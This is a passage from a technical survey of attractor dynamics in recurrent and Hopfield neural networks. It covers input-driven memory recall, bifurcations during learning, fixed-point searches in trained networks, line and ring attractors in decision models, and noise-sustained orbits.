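Betteti and colleagues instead let the input change the weights for as long as it lasts:

$$\dot x = -x + W(u)\Psi(x), \qquad W(u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_\mu \alpha_\mu\, \xi^\mu (\xi^\mu)^\top, \qquad \alpha_\mu = \frac{1}{N}\,\xi^\mu \cdot u.$$

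The *saliency* $\alpha_\mu$ measures how strongly the input resembles pattern $\mu$. (The published formula for $\alpha_\mu$ omits the factor $1/N$, but the simulated inputs require it.) Each pattern contributes to the weights in proportion to its saliency, so the input can strengthen one memory and weaken the others.

### When only the right memory remains

A memory in this model is a fixed point of the form $x = \gamma\xi^\mu$. If the patterns are orthogonal, meaning that their overlaps with each other are zero, the equation reduces to

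$$\gamma = \alpha_\mu\,\psi(\gamma),$$

where $\psi$ is the squashing function, with a steepest slope of 1. For tanh, this is the condition for a single neuron with self-weight $\alpha_\mu$ and no bias. As with that neuron, a nonzero solution exists only if $\alpha_\mu$ is greater than 1.

The memory must also be stable. The largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian there is $-1 + \alpha_{\max}\psi'(\gamma)$, where $\alpha_{\max}$ is the largest saliency. For the memory with that saliency, this is always negative. For the others, tanh gives the stability threshold

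$$\alpha^* = \frac{\operatorname{artanh}(q)}{q}, \qquad q = \sqrt{1 - 1/\alpha_{\max}}.$$

When the largest saliency is 2, the threshold is 1.25. A network with two memories then behaves as follows:

| Saliency of memory 1 | Saliency of memory 2 | Stable states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Zero activity only |
| 2 | 0.9 | Memory 1 and its reverse; memory 2 is not a fixed point |
| 2 | 1.1 | Memory 1 and its reverse; memory 2 is a saddle |
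| 2 | 1.5 | Both memories and their reverses |

Betteti and colleagues claim that a sufficiently dominant input makes the correct memory the only minimum. This holds if a pattern and its reverse count as one memory and every other pattern has a saliency below 1, because the feedback then cannot sustain a component along those patterns. When several saliencies exceed 1, the thresholds show which memories are stable but don't rule out stable mixtures of patterns.

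The threshold also rises slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the largest saliency. A memory with saliency 2 becomes unstable only when the largest saliency reaches about 12, so an input that mixes several memories will often leave more than one of them stable.

In simulations without noise, a classical network under a constant mixed input settled on a mixture of memories. The clamped network and the input-driven network both recalled the memory that dominated the input. When the input changed, the input-driven network stayed with its previous memory for a while before switching, or never switched if that memory remained stable under the new input.

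Strong noise solved this problem. In a test with 1,024 neurons, the input-driven network switched correctly, while the clamped network went wrong as soon as the input ended. The input-driven network had an advantage in this comparison because its input stayed on throughout recall. It also did not respond to a misleading change of input that lasted two time units, but it did respond to one that lasted five.

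The competing memories remained attractors in this test, so their removal does not explain the results. The test used the steep function tanh(10x), which affects stability in the same way as multiplying every saliency by ten. With this function and a largest saliency between 2 and 3.5, a memory is stable if its saliency is at least about 0.25, and the other memories had saliencies of 0.8 or more. The noise carried the state out of these memories towards the dominant memory, which has the lowest energy of the stored patterns.

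### Letting one memory call up the next

With a constant input, this network stops at one memory. Betteti, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Flows*, published in November 2026, make it move through a sequence by replacing the outside input with a slow variable $z$ inside the network:

$$\tau_x\,\dot x = -x + W(z)\Psi(x), \qquad \tau_z\,\dot z = -z + \kappa A\,m(x), \qquad \tau_x \ll \tau_z.$$

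The fast state $x$ settles on a memory, and $m(x)$ lists how much the network's output overlaps with each memory. The matrix $A$ specifies which memory follows which, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the feedback. Each component of $z$ controls the saliency of one memory. While a memory is active, its saliency decays and its successor's grows. The active memory eventually becomes unstable, and the state jumps to the successor.

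The energy argument no longer applies to the whole system, because $z$ keeps changing the energy landscape. The attractor can now be a cycle through several memories. If $z$ were frozen, the current memory would usually look like a stable state, even though the full network is about to leave it.

For the squashing function $x/(1+|x|)$, Betteti and colleagues calculate that a sequence can sustain itself only if $\kappa$ is at least about 12.74. At $\kappa = 15$, their equation gives a minimum starting saliency of about 2.3 for the network to cycle indefinitely, and below that the activity dies out.

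They tested this on 256 neurons with 15 memories, five of them in a cycle. With orthogonal memories, the sequence died out at $\kappa = 9$ and continued at $\kappa = 15$, as predicted. With random memories, weak transitions continued even at $\kappa = 9$, probably because the patterns interfered with each other. Strongly correlated memories prevented correct transitions altogether. The theory allows each memory only one successor, and it does not establish how much the jumps depend on small amounts of noise or numerical error.

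### Attractors that appear and vanish during learning

The Hebbian rule above stores all the patterns in one step. In *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, Essex and colleagues followed a network of 81 neurons as it learned gradually, with each weight $\omega_{ij}$ drifting towards the product of the two neurons' outputs:

$$B\,\dot\omega_{ij} = -\omega_{ij} + F(x_i)F(x_j), \qquad B = 300.$$

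The training stimuli were six random patterns of +1s and −1s. Each lasted 12 time units, and the sequence repeated for 6,000 units.

The network has too many weights for anyone to map every bifurcation boundary. But the weights follow a single path during training, so the training time specifies all of them. Essex and colleagues could therefore do an ordinary bifurcation analysis with training time as the only parameter. They froze the weights at successive times, removed the stimulus and tracked the fixed points.

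At first the only attractor was zero activity. At time 6.5 it became unstable and two attractors appeared, one on each side. This is a *pitchfork bifurcation*, which also occurs in the single neuron with no bias when its self-weight passes 1. Two folds at time 22.9 added two more attractors, and four folds at about 35.9 added another four. The folds come in pairs because, without a stimulus, the reverse of every fixed point is also a fixed point. A new memory therefore adds at least one attractor that the network was not trained to have.

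Many of the attractors did not last. At time 200, a search from more than 1,000 starting states found only two, one for the third pattern and one shared by the other five. At the end of training there were eight attractors. Four each matched a single pattern, one matched more than one pattern, and three matched none. With a second set of six random patterns, every pattern had its own attractor, so a network's success with one training set is weak evidence of how it will do with another.

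Memories can vanish abruptly even though the weights change smoothly. At time 508.9, two attractors had each moved very close to a saddle, and by 509.0 all four points had disappeared in two fold bifurcations. After time 6,000, Essex and colleagues switched to a new set of six patterns. One of the old memories vanished in the same way at about 6,065, before the network had seen every new pattern once. Machine-learning researchers call such a loss *catastrophic forgetting*. Bifurcations also occur in networks that learn by gradient descent.

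Essex and colleagues argue that forgetting happens when the weights recross a boundary they crossed earlier. They show this fully for a three-neuron network, where the weights cross the pitchfork boundary at about time 48, return at 52 and cross it again at 79. For 81 neurons, the fixed points and their eigenvalues clearly show attractors vanishing in folds, but the claim that the weights recross the same boundary is partly inferred.

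They also mapped basins on two-dimensional slices of the 81-dimensional state space. The boundaries between basins ran through saddles with one unstable direction. The first two attractors to appear had the largest basins on these slices, but the slices lay near the origin, where those attractors formed, so these basins may look larger than they are.

These are all attractors of the network without a stimulus. During training, each neuron received an input of +30 or −30, while the other neurons together could contribute at most about 17.5. The stimulus therefore determined the sign of every neuron and drove it far into the flat part of its curve, which left only one stable state for each stimulus. Testing with the training stimuli on would reveal only that state, even at the end of training, when the same weights have eight stable states without a stimulus.

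## A trained three-bit memory and the search for its fixed points

The symmetric weights of a Hopfield network guarantee an energy function, which limits where the state can settle. Networks trained to reduce their error on a task usually have asymmetric weights, which don't guarantee one. Nobody chooses these networks' attractors in advance, so researchers have to search for them. The most common search method comes from Sussillo and Barak, who applied it to a network trained to remember three bits.

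The network has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero most of the time but occasionally delivers a brief pulse of +1 or −1. The matching output must hold the sign of the latest pulse and ignore the other two inputs. Engineers call this kind of one-bit memory a flip-flop. Three bits have eight combinations, so the network needs eight memory states.

The network has 1,000 neurons with random connections. Training changes only the output weights, but the outputs feed back into the network, so training also changes the network's dynamics. The training procedure doesn't specify any fixed points.

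### Finding the points that a running network avoids

Stable fixed points are easy to find, because a network left to run will settle on one. Running the equations backwards finds points that repel in every direction, but neither method finds saddles, which attract in some directions and repel in others.

The two-variable example from the first section has a saddle at the origin, but a run from (0.1, 0) ends at the attractor (1, ½). A run would approach the saddle only if it started exactly on the boundary between the basins, and in practice rounding errors would soon push the state off that boundary.

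Sussillo and Barak therefore minimize a different quantity,

$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(x)|^2,$$

where $F(x)$ is the velocity of the state. (In discrete time, $F$ is the change in one step.) This is half the squared speed, so it is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else.

Close to a fixed point with Jacobian $J$, a small displacement $d$ produces a velocity of about $Jd$, so $q$ is about $\tfrac{1}{2}|Jd|^2$. Unless $J$ has a zero eigenvalue, $q$ increases in every direction from the fixed point, whether the dynamics attract or repel there. Every such fixed point is therefore a local minimum of $q$. At the saddle in the example, $q$ has curvatures of 0.12 and 2.13, although one eigenvalue of $J$ is positive. Minimizing $q$ from (0.1, 0) leads to the saddle.

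The search is repeated from many different starting states, because each run finds at most one fixed point. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each fixed point then show how many unstable directions it has.

### Twenty-six fixed points

Sussillo and Barak ran the trained network through all 24 possible switches of a single bit and picked 600 states at random from these runs. Starting from each one, they minimized $q$ with the inputs set to zero. The search found 26 distinct fixed points:

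| Unstable directions | Number of points | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | The eight memories |
| 1 | 16 | Saddles between memories |
| 4 | 2 | None that is obvious |

The simplest hand-built solution would use three independent neurons, each with two stable states and an unstable one between them, giving 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points. Eight are memories, twelve have one unstable direction, six have two, and one has three. Each pair of memories that differ in one bit would have exactly one saddle between them, whereas some pairs in the trained network have more than one.

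Sussillo and Barak tested whether the saddles matter by examining the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1). They raised the height of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer to one of the saddles, and above a certain pulse height, the state went on to the new memory.

This saddle lies on the boundary between the two basins. The pulse moves the state towards this boundary, and the bit depends on which side the state is on when the pulse ends. A state very close to the boundary takes a long time to leave the saddle. In the two-variable example, each tenfold reduction in the distance from the boundary adds about 6.3 time units to this delay. An output read too soon after a pulse that leaves the state near the boundary may therefore match neither memory.

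In this task, the input only pushes the state, so it makes sense to search for fixed points with the inputs set to zero. For a sine-wave generator in the same paper, the search had to include the input, because the relevant fixed points did not exist without it.

### Slow points and false fixed points

A search can also stop where the speed is low but not zero. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with

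$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2 - (x_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{4} + a), \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

For negative $a$ there are two fixed points, which meet and vanish in a fold at $a = 0$. For small positive $a$ there are none, but $q$ still has a local minimum at $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{a}{2})$, where its value is $a^2/4$. This minimum is a ghost, like the slow region in the single neuron. At $a = 0.0001$, $q$ is $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ there, but the state still drifts past in about 630 time units.

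The gradient of $q$ is $J^\top F$, so a search can stop at a point with nonzero speed only if the Jacobian $J$ has a zero eigenvalue there. In the example, the eigenvalues at the ghost are 0 and −2 (the paper gives the second as −√2). A candidate with an eigenvalue very close to zero is therefore worth checking more carefully, although a true fixed point near a fold also has such an eigenvalue.

Some networks rely on slow points. Sussillo and Barak trained 100 neurons to output the average of the last two input pulses, each of which could take any value between −1 and 1. An ideal solution would store the two values on a plane of stable fixed points. The trained network instead had a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with just two fixed points on it, only one of which was stable along the sheet. Drift along the sheet was negligible over a typical trial of about 30 seconds but showed up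 in simulations of 1,000 seconds. The network would probably lose the stored values if it had to hold them for much longer than in training.

### How slow is slow enough?

A numerical search rarely brings $q$ to exactly zero, so the user has to choose a cut-off below which a point counts as fixed. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts*, a 2023 paper on recovering dynamics from brain recordings, uses one of the loosest published cut-offs. It accepts points with $q$ below 0.007 and merges points less than 1 apart. Golub and Sussillo released the method as a toolbox, FixedPointFinder, in 2018, and the version in the software library canns has a final cut-off of $10^{-8}$ and merges points within 0.001 of each other. Since the speed is $\sqrt{2q}$, the 2023 paper's cut-off allows speeds more than 800 times higher than the one in canns.

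The looser cutoff may have been acceptable, because the points it excluded had much larger $q$. But the same cutoff can be stricter in one network than in another, since $q$ adds up the squared speeds of all the neurons and depends on the units of time and activity. *JEDI* (2026), which infers neural dynamics from recordings, uses a cutoff of $10^{-15}$ for a network trained on a memory task and $10^{-9}$ for recordings from the motor cortex.

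A relative cut-off is easier to interpret. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) starts its search from 1,000 states sampled during normal behaviour and accepts a point only if the network's speed there is orders of magnitude lower than in normal operation.

Noise can also shift the fixed points. If it enters before the activation function, the average output differs from the output at the average input, because the function is curved. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) therefore searches for fixed points twice, with and without a correction for noise, and measures how far each point moves.

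### Why the list may be incomplete

Running a search from many starting states cannot prove that it has found every fixed point. For the three-bit network, two simple checks show that the search missed some.

The first uses symmetry. The network has tanh neurons and no biases, so without input its equations stay the same if every activity changes sign. This makes zero activity a fixed point, and all other fixed points come in opposite pairs. The total must therefore be odd, but the search found 26.

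The second check uses the number of unstable directions at each fixed point. When a network's activity stays bounded, as it does here, and no eigenvalue is zero, there must be exactly one more fixed point with an even number of unstable directions than with an odd number. The three independent neurons satisfy this rule, with 8 + 6 = 14 even points and 12 + 1 = 13 odd ones. The list for the trained network has 8 + 2 = 10 even points and 16 odd ones, so at least seven even points must be missing.

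The missing points may be irrelevant to the task. Sussillo and Barak started the search from normal activity because that was what they wanted to explain. But the missing points could matter if a new input or a disturbance moved the network's state elsewhere. Passing the second check would not rule out missing points either, because an undiscovered attractor and its saddle add one even and one odd point, which leaves the difference between the two counts unchanged.

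Later studies have used many more starting states, but they usually still take them from the states that the network visited. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), for example, uses 10,000 states that its networks visited while classifying text. Some searches also filter their results by distance. One criterion in *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023) keeps only fixed points within a distance of 1 from a visited state, and the canns version of FixedPointFinder discards unusually distant points by default. These filters remove numerical artifacts, but they can also remove attractors that ordinary tests would miss.

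### Following a curve through the fixed points

Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, describe a search that depends less on the starting states. It follows a *directional fiber*, which is the set of all states whose velocity is parallel to a chosen direction $c$:

$$F(x) = \alpha c.$$

$\alpha$ varies along the fiber, and the fixed points are where it is zero. Every fixed point lies on the fiber because zero velocity counts as parallel to every direction. In the two-variable example, the states with purely horizontal velocity form the line $x_2 = x_1/2$. Following this line from (−1, −½) through the saddle at the origin to (1, ½) reaches all three fixed points.

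In a larger network, the fiber may have several separate pieces, and following one will miss any fixed points on the others. Katz and Reggia compared their method with a conventional solver and took care to exclude duplicates and rounding errors. On one 64-neuron network, the fiber method found 694 fixed points that the solver missed, while the solver found 476 that the fiber method missed. Neither list was close to complete. Katz and Reggia knew of no efficient method that finds every fixed point of an arbitrary network, though exact enumeration is possible for some ReLU networks. Stubenrauch, Keup and Kurth note in *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks* (2025) that for large chaotic networks, even the location of the fixed points is unknown.

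### What fixed points leave out

Even a complete list of fixed points would not show the whole boundary between two basins, or how large a push is needed to cross it. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, train a second network to approximate a function $\psi$ that grows at a fixed exponential rate along every trajectory. A trajectory that starts where $\psi$ is zero stays where $\psi$ is zero, and with suitable training these states form the boundary. For the cubic equation without input, one such function is $x/\sqrt{|1-x^2|}$, which is zero at the unstable point.

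In a 64-neuron network with a one-bit memory, this method found a shorter push than one aimed straight at the other memory. It also found an unstable cycle that formed the boundary between two stable cycles in a system with no fixed points, where minimizing $q$ is useless. Dabholkar and Barak give no guarantee of how accurately the learned function places the boundary.

A list of fixed points also does not show which one best describes the motion at a given state. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021), Smith, Linderman and Sussillo trained the network together with a function that selects a suitable point. Their method reproduced the motion of a three-bit memory with much less error than the usual approach. But the joint training pushes the network towards dynamics that are easy to approximate, so the result may not describe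 a network trained in the ordinary way.

Researchers still use fixed-point searches widely. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) applies one to the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that updates its state over a series of internal steps. The fixed point moves at every step, and the state follows one step behind. On average, the state was 5.9 away from the previous fixed point and 41.4 away from the current one. An untrained version also had attracting fixed points, so attraction alone is not evidence of learning.

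Findings from one network may also not apply to another trained on the same task. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms after brief pulses. Some switches moved the average activity close to a different unstable fixed point, while others changed which neurons were active or how their oscillations lined up. The mechanism for a given switch varied between networks.

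### A map of the switches

When pulses switch a network between stored memories, it is useful to know which switches are possible and how easily a pulse can cause them. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019) represent this as a graph in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*. Each node is a stable fixed point, and an arrow from one node to another means that a large enough push can move the network from the first to the second. They call the whole structure an *excitable network attractor*.

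The *excitability threshold* of an arrow is the shortest distance from the first fixed point $p_i$ to the basin of the second, $p_j$:

$$\delta(p_i, p_j) = \inf\{\|x - p_i\| : x \text{ lies in the basin of } p_j\}.$$

In a network with hundreds of neurons, the shortest route may run in a direction that no input can push the state. Ceni and colleagues therefore also define an input-driven threshold, computed using only the states that the task's inputs can reach from $p_i$. It is never smaller than the first threshold. Both thresholds measure how far the state must move, so converting them into a pulse height requires the input weights.

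A network of two neurons, each storing one bit, shows how the thresholds work. A positive connection between the neurons favours states in which the bits agree. In one version, a push of 0.49 was enough to move the network from a state where the bits differed to one where they agreed. The reverse switch needed 1.39, and flipping both matching bits needed 1.42. As the connection gets stronger, the first threshold shrinks until the states with different bits become unstable.

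For larger networks, Ceni and colleagues estimate the graph in four steps:

1. Minimize $q$ from states on a recorded run, and keep the stable fixed points.
2. Record how each input pulse moves the state near each of these points, and find the few directions that account for most of this movement.
3. Place a grid of starting states along those directions, and run the network from each one without input.
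4. Note where each run ends, and take the nearest grid state that leads to another memory as the threshold for that switch.

They also calculate each switch's *effective excitability*, which is the share of escaping grid states that end at the new memory, divided by the threshold. A high value means the new basin is close, large or both.

### Tracing an error to an extra attractor

Ceni and colleagues applied the method to a reservoir computer with 500 neurons, trained to remember two bits. Its average squared error was low, around 0.001, but near step 13,200 its output was clearly wrong when it should have been (−1, −1).

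The graph had six stable states, but the task required only four. One of the extra states gave an output of (−0.84, −0.40). A fairly strong arrow led to it from the correct memory, whose output was (−1.03, −1.07), and a pulse had sent the network along this arrow. The extra state was an untrained attractor, and the network could stay there until another pulse moved it.

Most of the arrows leading out of the extra states pointed to correct memories, so later pulses tended to return the network to a correct state. This helps explain why the average error stayed low. The two extra memories were not apparent from that average, but the graph showed both the faulty state and the switch that led to it.

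The graph may also help predict how well a network tolerates noise. Ceni and colleagues compared two networks with nearly the same training error of about 0.0001. One had unwanted arrows and unequal excitabilities, and its performance collapsed at a noise level of 0.08. The other had neither problem and did not fail until the noise reached 0.14. This fits the explanation, but two networks are weak evidence for a general rule.

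The grid makes the method practical only for inputs that push the state in a few directions. With 12 values per direction, three directions require 1,728 runs, but ten would require about 62 billion. A coarse grid can also miss a narrow basin. But a run that ends at a state not on the list would reveal an attractor that the first search missed.

The arrows also show only what a pulse does after the network has settled. In these experiments, a pulse arrived with probability 0.1 at each step, so pulses sometimes came on consecutive steps. The second pulse could then send the state somewhere that a graph built around the settled states does not show. A pulse of an untested height or direction could do the same, even if every fixed point stayed where it was.

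## Trained networks whose stable behaviour exists only under a particular input

The three-bit memory receives no input between pulses, so its eight memories must be stable at zero input. Many trained networks instead receive input continuously, and their stable behaviour can depend on it. Sussillo and Barak trained one such network, with 200 neurons, to produce a sine wave whose frequency depends on a constant input.

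### A sine wave for each input level

The network receives a constant input at one of 51 levels between about 0.25 and 1.25. The matching frequencies are evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time, so one cycle lasts between about 10 and 63 time units. In training, Sussillo and Barak first drove the network with a sine wave of the right frequency to bring it to a suitable starting state, but the trained network needs only the constant input.

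They searched for fixed points by minimizing the squared speed, as they had for the three-bit memory, but kept the input in the equations. At each of the 51 input levels, they found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with 198 stable directions and two unstable ones. The unstable directions have a pair of complex eigenvalues, $a \pm i\omega$, so a small displacement along them spirals outwards, turning through $\omega$ radians per unit of time. At every level, $\omega$ was very close to the target frequency.

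This agreement was not guaranteed, because the network oscillates far from the fixed point. Consider a spiral with radius $r$ and angle $\theta$:

$$\dot r = ar - r^3, \qquad \dot\theta = \omega - br^2.$$

The fixed point at $r = 0$ has eigenvalues $a \pm i\omega$, but the state settles on a cycle of radius $\sqrt a$, where the frequency is $\omega - ab$. The eigenvalues predict this frequency well only if $ab$ is small. In the trained network, the linear approximation remained good even far from the fixed point. Along all 51 trajectories, the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term.

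None of these fixed points exists at zero input. A small change in a constant input usually just moves a fixed point, but zero is well outside the training range, so training did not determine what the network does there. Searching for fixed points at zero input would therefore reveal little about the 51 oscillations.

At the four slowest frequencies, the search found a second fixed point, outside the oscillation. The counting rule from the previous section implies an odd total, so the search probably missed at least one. If a missed point is stable, the network could come to rest there instead of oscillating.

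### Choosing between colour and motion

In 2013, Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues described an experiment in which monkeys watched moving coloured dots. A cue indicated whether to report the dominant colour or the dominant direction of motion, so the same dots could require different answers. *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics* explains that the task required adding up the relevant evidence over time because the stimulus was noisy.

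Mante and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on this task. Two sensory inputs, $s_1$ and $s_2$, carry the evidence about colour and motion, and each can be positive or negative. Two context inputs indicate which sensory input is relevant. The final output should match the sign of that input.

Mante and colleagues explained the trained network with a *line attractor*. An ideal line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points. The state moves onto the line from either side and stays where it lands, so its position along the line can store a running total of the evidence. In the trained network, the line consisted of slow points, with a stable fixed point for each of the two choices.

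A two-variable system shows how context could determine which evidence counts:

$$\dot x_1 = c\,x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2.$$

Every state with $x_2 = 0$ is a fixed point. A pulse that raises $x_2$ to 1 fades, but it moves $x_1$ by $c$ as it fades. The pulse counts as evidence if $c = 1$ and has no lasting effect if $c = 0$. In general, a push $i$ moves the state along the line of fixed points by $s \cdot i$, where $s$ is the *selection vector*, which is $(1, c)$ in this system. A context input can change the selection vector without changing the weights, by moving neurons along their activation curves.

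Context could also change how the evidence enters the network. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* presents this and a change of selection vector as the two main candidate mechanisms. Recordings from monkeys have not shown which is correct. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted one model with context-dependent connections and another with context-dependent inputs, and the two performed equally well.

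### Reducing the decision network to one variable

Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, including Mante, question whether the line attractor is a line of resting states in *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics* (*Nature Communications*, July 2026). Their re-analysis uses *spectral submanifolds*, low-dimensional curves or surfaces that capture a network's slow motion.

A spectral submanifold passes through a fixed point in the direction of chosen eigenvectors, usually the slowest ones. Any trajectory that starts on it stays on it. Take the system

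$$\dot x = -0.3x, \qquad \dot y = -y + x^2.$$

The curve $y = 2.5x^2$ is a spectral submanifold of the fixed point at the origin. The gap between the state and this curve, $y - 2.5x^2$, shrinks like $e^{-t}$, faster than the motion along the curve, so after a short time the single equation $\dot x = -0.3x$ describes the whole system. Trajectories that start on other curves through the origin can also stay on them, but this is the only such curve that is smooth to every order.

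For a trained network, Marraffa and colleagues fit the surface to simulated runs and then fit a polynomial equation to the motion on it. They need the approximate location of at least one fixed point, and a clear gap between the slow and fast eigenvalues helps them choose the number of variables. For a 100-neuron decision network, one variable $\eta$ was enough:

$$\dot\eta = a_1\eta + a_2\eta^2 + a_3\eta^3 + a_4\eta^4 + a_5\eta^5.$$

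With evidence present, this equation reproduced test runs with a normalized error of about 0.03. The fixed points depended on the relevant evidence:

| Relevant evidence | Stable fixed points | End of a run that starts near zero activity |
|---|---|---|
| None | One near zero activity, one for each choice | The point near zero activity |
| Clearly positive | One for each choice | The positive choice |
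| Clearly negative | One for each choice | The negative choice |

With clear evidence, a single unstable point separates the two choices. Without evidence, the state quickly approaches a curve and then moves slowly along it towards the central stable point. Marraffa and colleagues conclude that this slow movement is what looked like a line attractor.

An equation with one variable shows how easily the two can be confused:

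$$\dot x = u - 0.1x + x^3 - x^5.$$

At $u = 0$, the network has stable fixed points at 0 and ±0.94 and unstable ones at ±0.34. Between the unstable points, the speed never exceeds 0.0124, so $q$ stays below $10^{-4}$. Sussillo and Barak used $10^{-4}$ as the cut-off when they mapped a plane of slow points in another network. A search of this network with the same cut-off would accept every state from −0.34 to 0.34, although only −0.34, 0 and 0.34 are fixed points.

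When $u$ rises above 0.0124, the central state disappears in a fold and a run started from zero goes to the positive choice. The trained network has four folds near zero evidence, but the result is similar. The weakest evidence in training was ±0.009, which lies inside the interval that contains the folds, so the central state may survive at that strength, and a network without noise could fail to reach either choice.

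Changing the context works differently. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, the preprint of the re-analysis, describes a gradual change from one context to the other while the two kinds of evidence pointed in opposite directions. The number and stability of the fixed points stayed the same, but the unstable point moved. Halfway through the change, it passed the network's starting state, which reversed the choice. Varying the irrelevant evidence had almost no effect.

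### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Both accounts describe motion along one dominant direction, a slow curve when the evidence input is off, and a stable fixed point for each choice. Mante and colleagues had already described their line as slow points rather than true fixed points, so the disagreement is smaller than it may seem.

The two accounts differ on what determines the choice. In the line-attractor account, the evidence pushes the state along the line, and the direction and size of the push decide the outcome. Marraffa and colleagues argue that the evidence moves the boundary between the two basins, and that the choice depends on which side of the boundary the network starts. At an evidence strength of 0.036, the network made the right choice because it started in the correct basin, even though the input pushed it along the curve towards the wrong one.

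The accounts also make different predictions if the evidence stops before a decision. A true line attractor would keep the partial total. In the one-variable equation above, a state of 0.2 falls to 0.1 in about nine time units, while a state of 0.4 continues to the positive choice. This difference could easily go unnoticed in short trials, but it should be visible with a longer delay after the evidence ends.

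The re-analysis covers only one decision network. It uses networks from *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (Krause, Cook and colleagues, 2022), so it may not describe the exact network that Mante and colleagues analysed in 2013.

### Other lines and rings

Apparent lines of fixed points also occur in networks that process text. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) reports about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve in each type of network tested. Its cut-off of $q < 10^{-8}$ allows a drift of up to 0.00014 per step, or 0.014 over a hundred words, which probably doesn't matter for the task. But approximate fixed points cannot show whether the curve is a true continuum or has only a few fixed points with slow drift between them.

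*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) found mostly alternating stable points and saddles along the slow curves of GRU and LSTM networks, two common designs that use gates to control their memory. In such a network, a stored value eventually drifts to the nearest stable point. A design with divisive normalization, which scales each neuron's activity by the activity of a group of neurons, had many more points that were nearly neutral along the curve.

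*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* also examines a 256-neuron network from Driscoll and colleagues that remembers an angle during a delay. Driscoll and colleagues had described a *ring attractor*, with a resting state for every angle. The re-analysis found only one stable point and one saddle on the ring, joined by two slow trajectories. Almost any stored angle would therefore drift to the same value if the delay lasted long enough. This result applies to the inputs during the delay, when the task and fixation signals are on and the stimulus is off.

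An arbitrarily small change in the weights can turn a true continuum of fixed points into slow drift. But a ring made of a few fixed points and the trajectories between them survives small changes if nearby states approach the ring faster than they move along it. This makes it less surprising that training produces approximate lines and rings.

The same method can find an oscillation. For a 100-neuron sine-wave generator, the re-analysis fitted a two-variable model with a limit cycle that attracts trajectories from all starting states. With a target frequency of 1.9 Hz, the model oscillated at 1.92 Hz and the full network at 1.91 Hz. This is more direct evidence of a stable oscillation than the eigenvalues at the central fixed point, which describe only how the state leaves that point.

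### An orbit that random input sustains

Noise can also give a network stable behaviour that it otherwise lacks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate systems that jump at random between hidden states, each of which emits symbols with its own probabilities. The simplest system has two states and a 5% chance of switching at each step. One state emits symbol 1 with probability 99%, and the other emits symbol 3 with the same probability.

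It would be natural to expect the trained network to have one attractor for each hidden state. The update rule is

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + V x_t),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $x_t$ is a list of new Gaussian random numbers at every step. The networks that Torre and colleagues analysed most closely had 150 neurons and 100 random inputs. Three outputs, each a weighted sum of the neurons' activities, determine the probabilities of the three symbols.

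Without input, every run ended at a single fixed point. The rule has no biases, so zero activity always maps to itself and must be that fixed point. All three outputs are zero there, so the network would emit the three symbols equally often, but the two-state system emits symbol 2 only 1% of the time.

With random input, the state moves in one direction around a closed orbit. The orbit has slow regions where one symbol dominates, and the state passes quickly between them. In networks that imitated three fully connected states or a cycle of four, several such orbits linked the slow regions. Without input, these networks also had only one fixed point.

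### How the orbit depends on noise and training

Torre and colleagues varied the input variance from 0.1 to 4 and report that the orbit's radius grew linearly with it, while the shape stayed the same. Their update rule implies that the radius should instead grow with the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, so four times the variance should double the radius. This is because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$, so if a network starts at zero, multiplying all its random inputs by $c$ multiplies every later state by $c$.

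By the same argument, the dominant symbol changes at the same steps at every noise level. The symbol probabilities do change, because larger outputs make them more extreme, so the network reproduces the right statistics only at roughly the noise level it had in training. The orbit shrinks towards zero as the noise does, with no minimum noise level below which it disappears.

This scaling limits what an analysis based on weak noise can explain. In the decision network, Marraffa and colleagues could treat noise as a small disturbance that turns a fixed point into a moving trajectory with the same stability. In the network of Torre and colleagues, no noise level is small in that sense, because the response has the same shape at every level. The eigenvalues at the fixed point don't help either, because at zero activity and zero input every neuron is exactly at the corner of the ReLU function,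 where the slope is undefined.

Torre and colleagues therefore started short runs from many points on the orbit and gave each run random input. In the slow regions, the dominant symbol took more than eight steps on average to change, and different random inputs sent runs from the same state along different paths. Once a run had left a slow region, new random input hardly affected its path to the next slow region.

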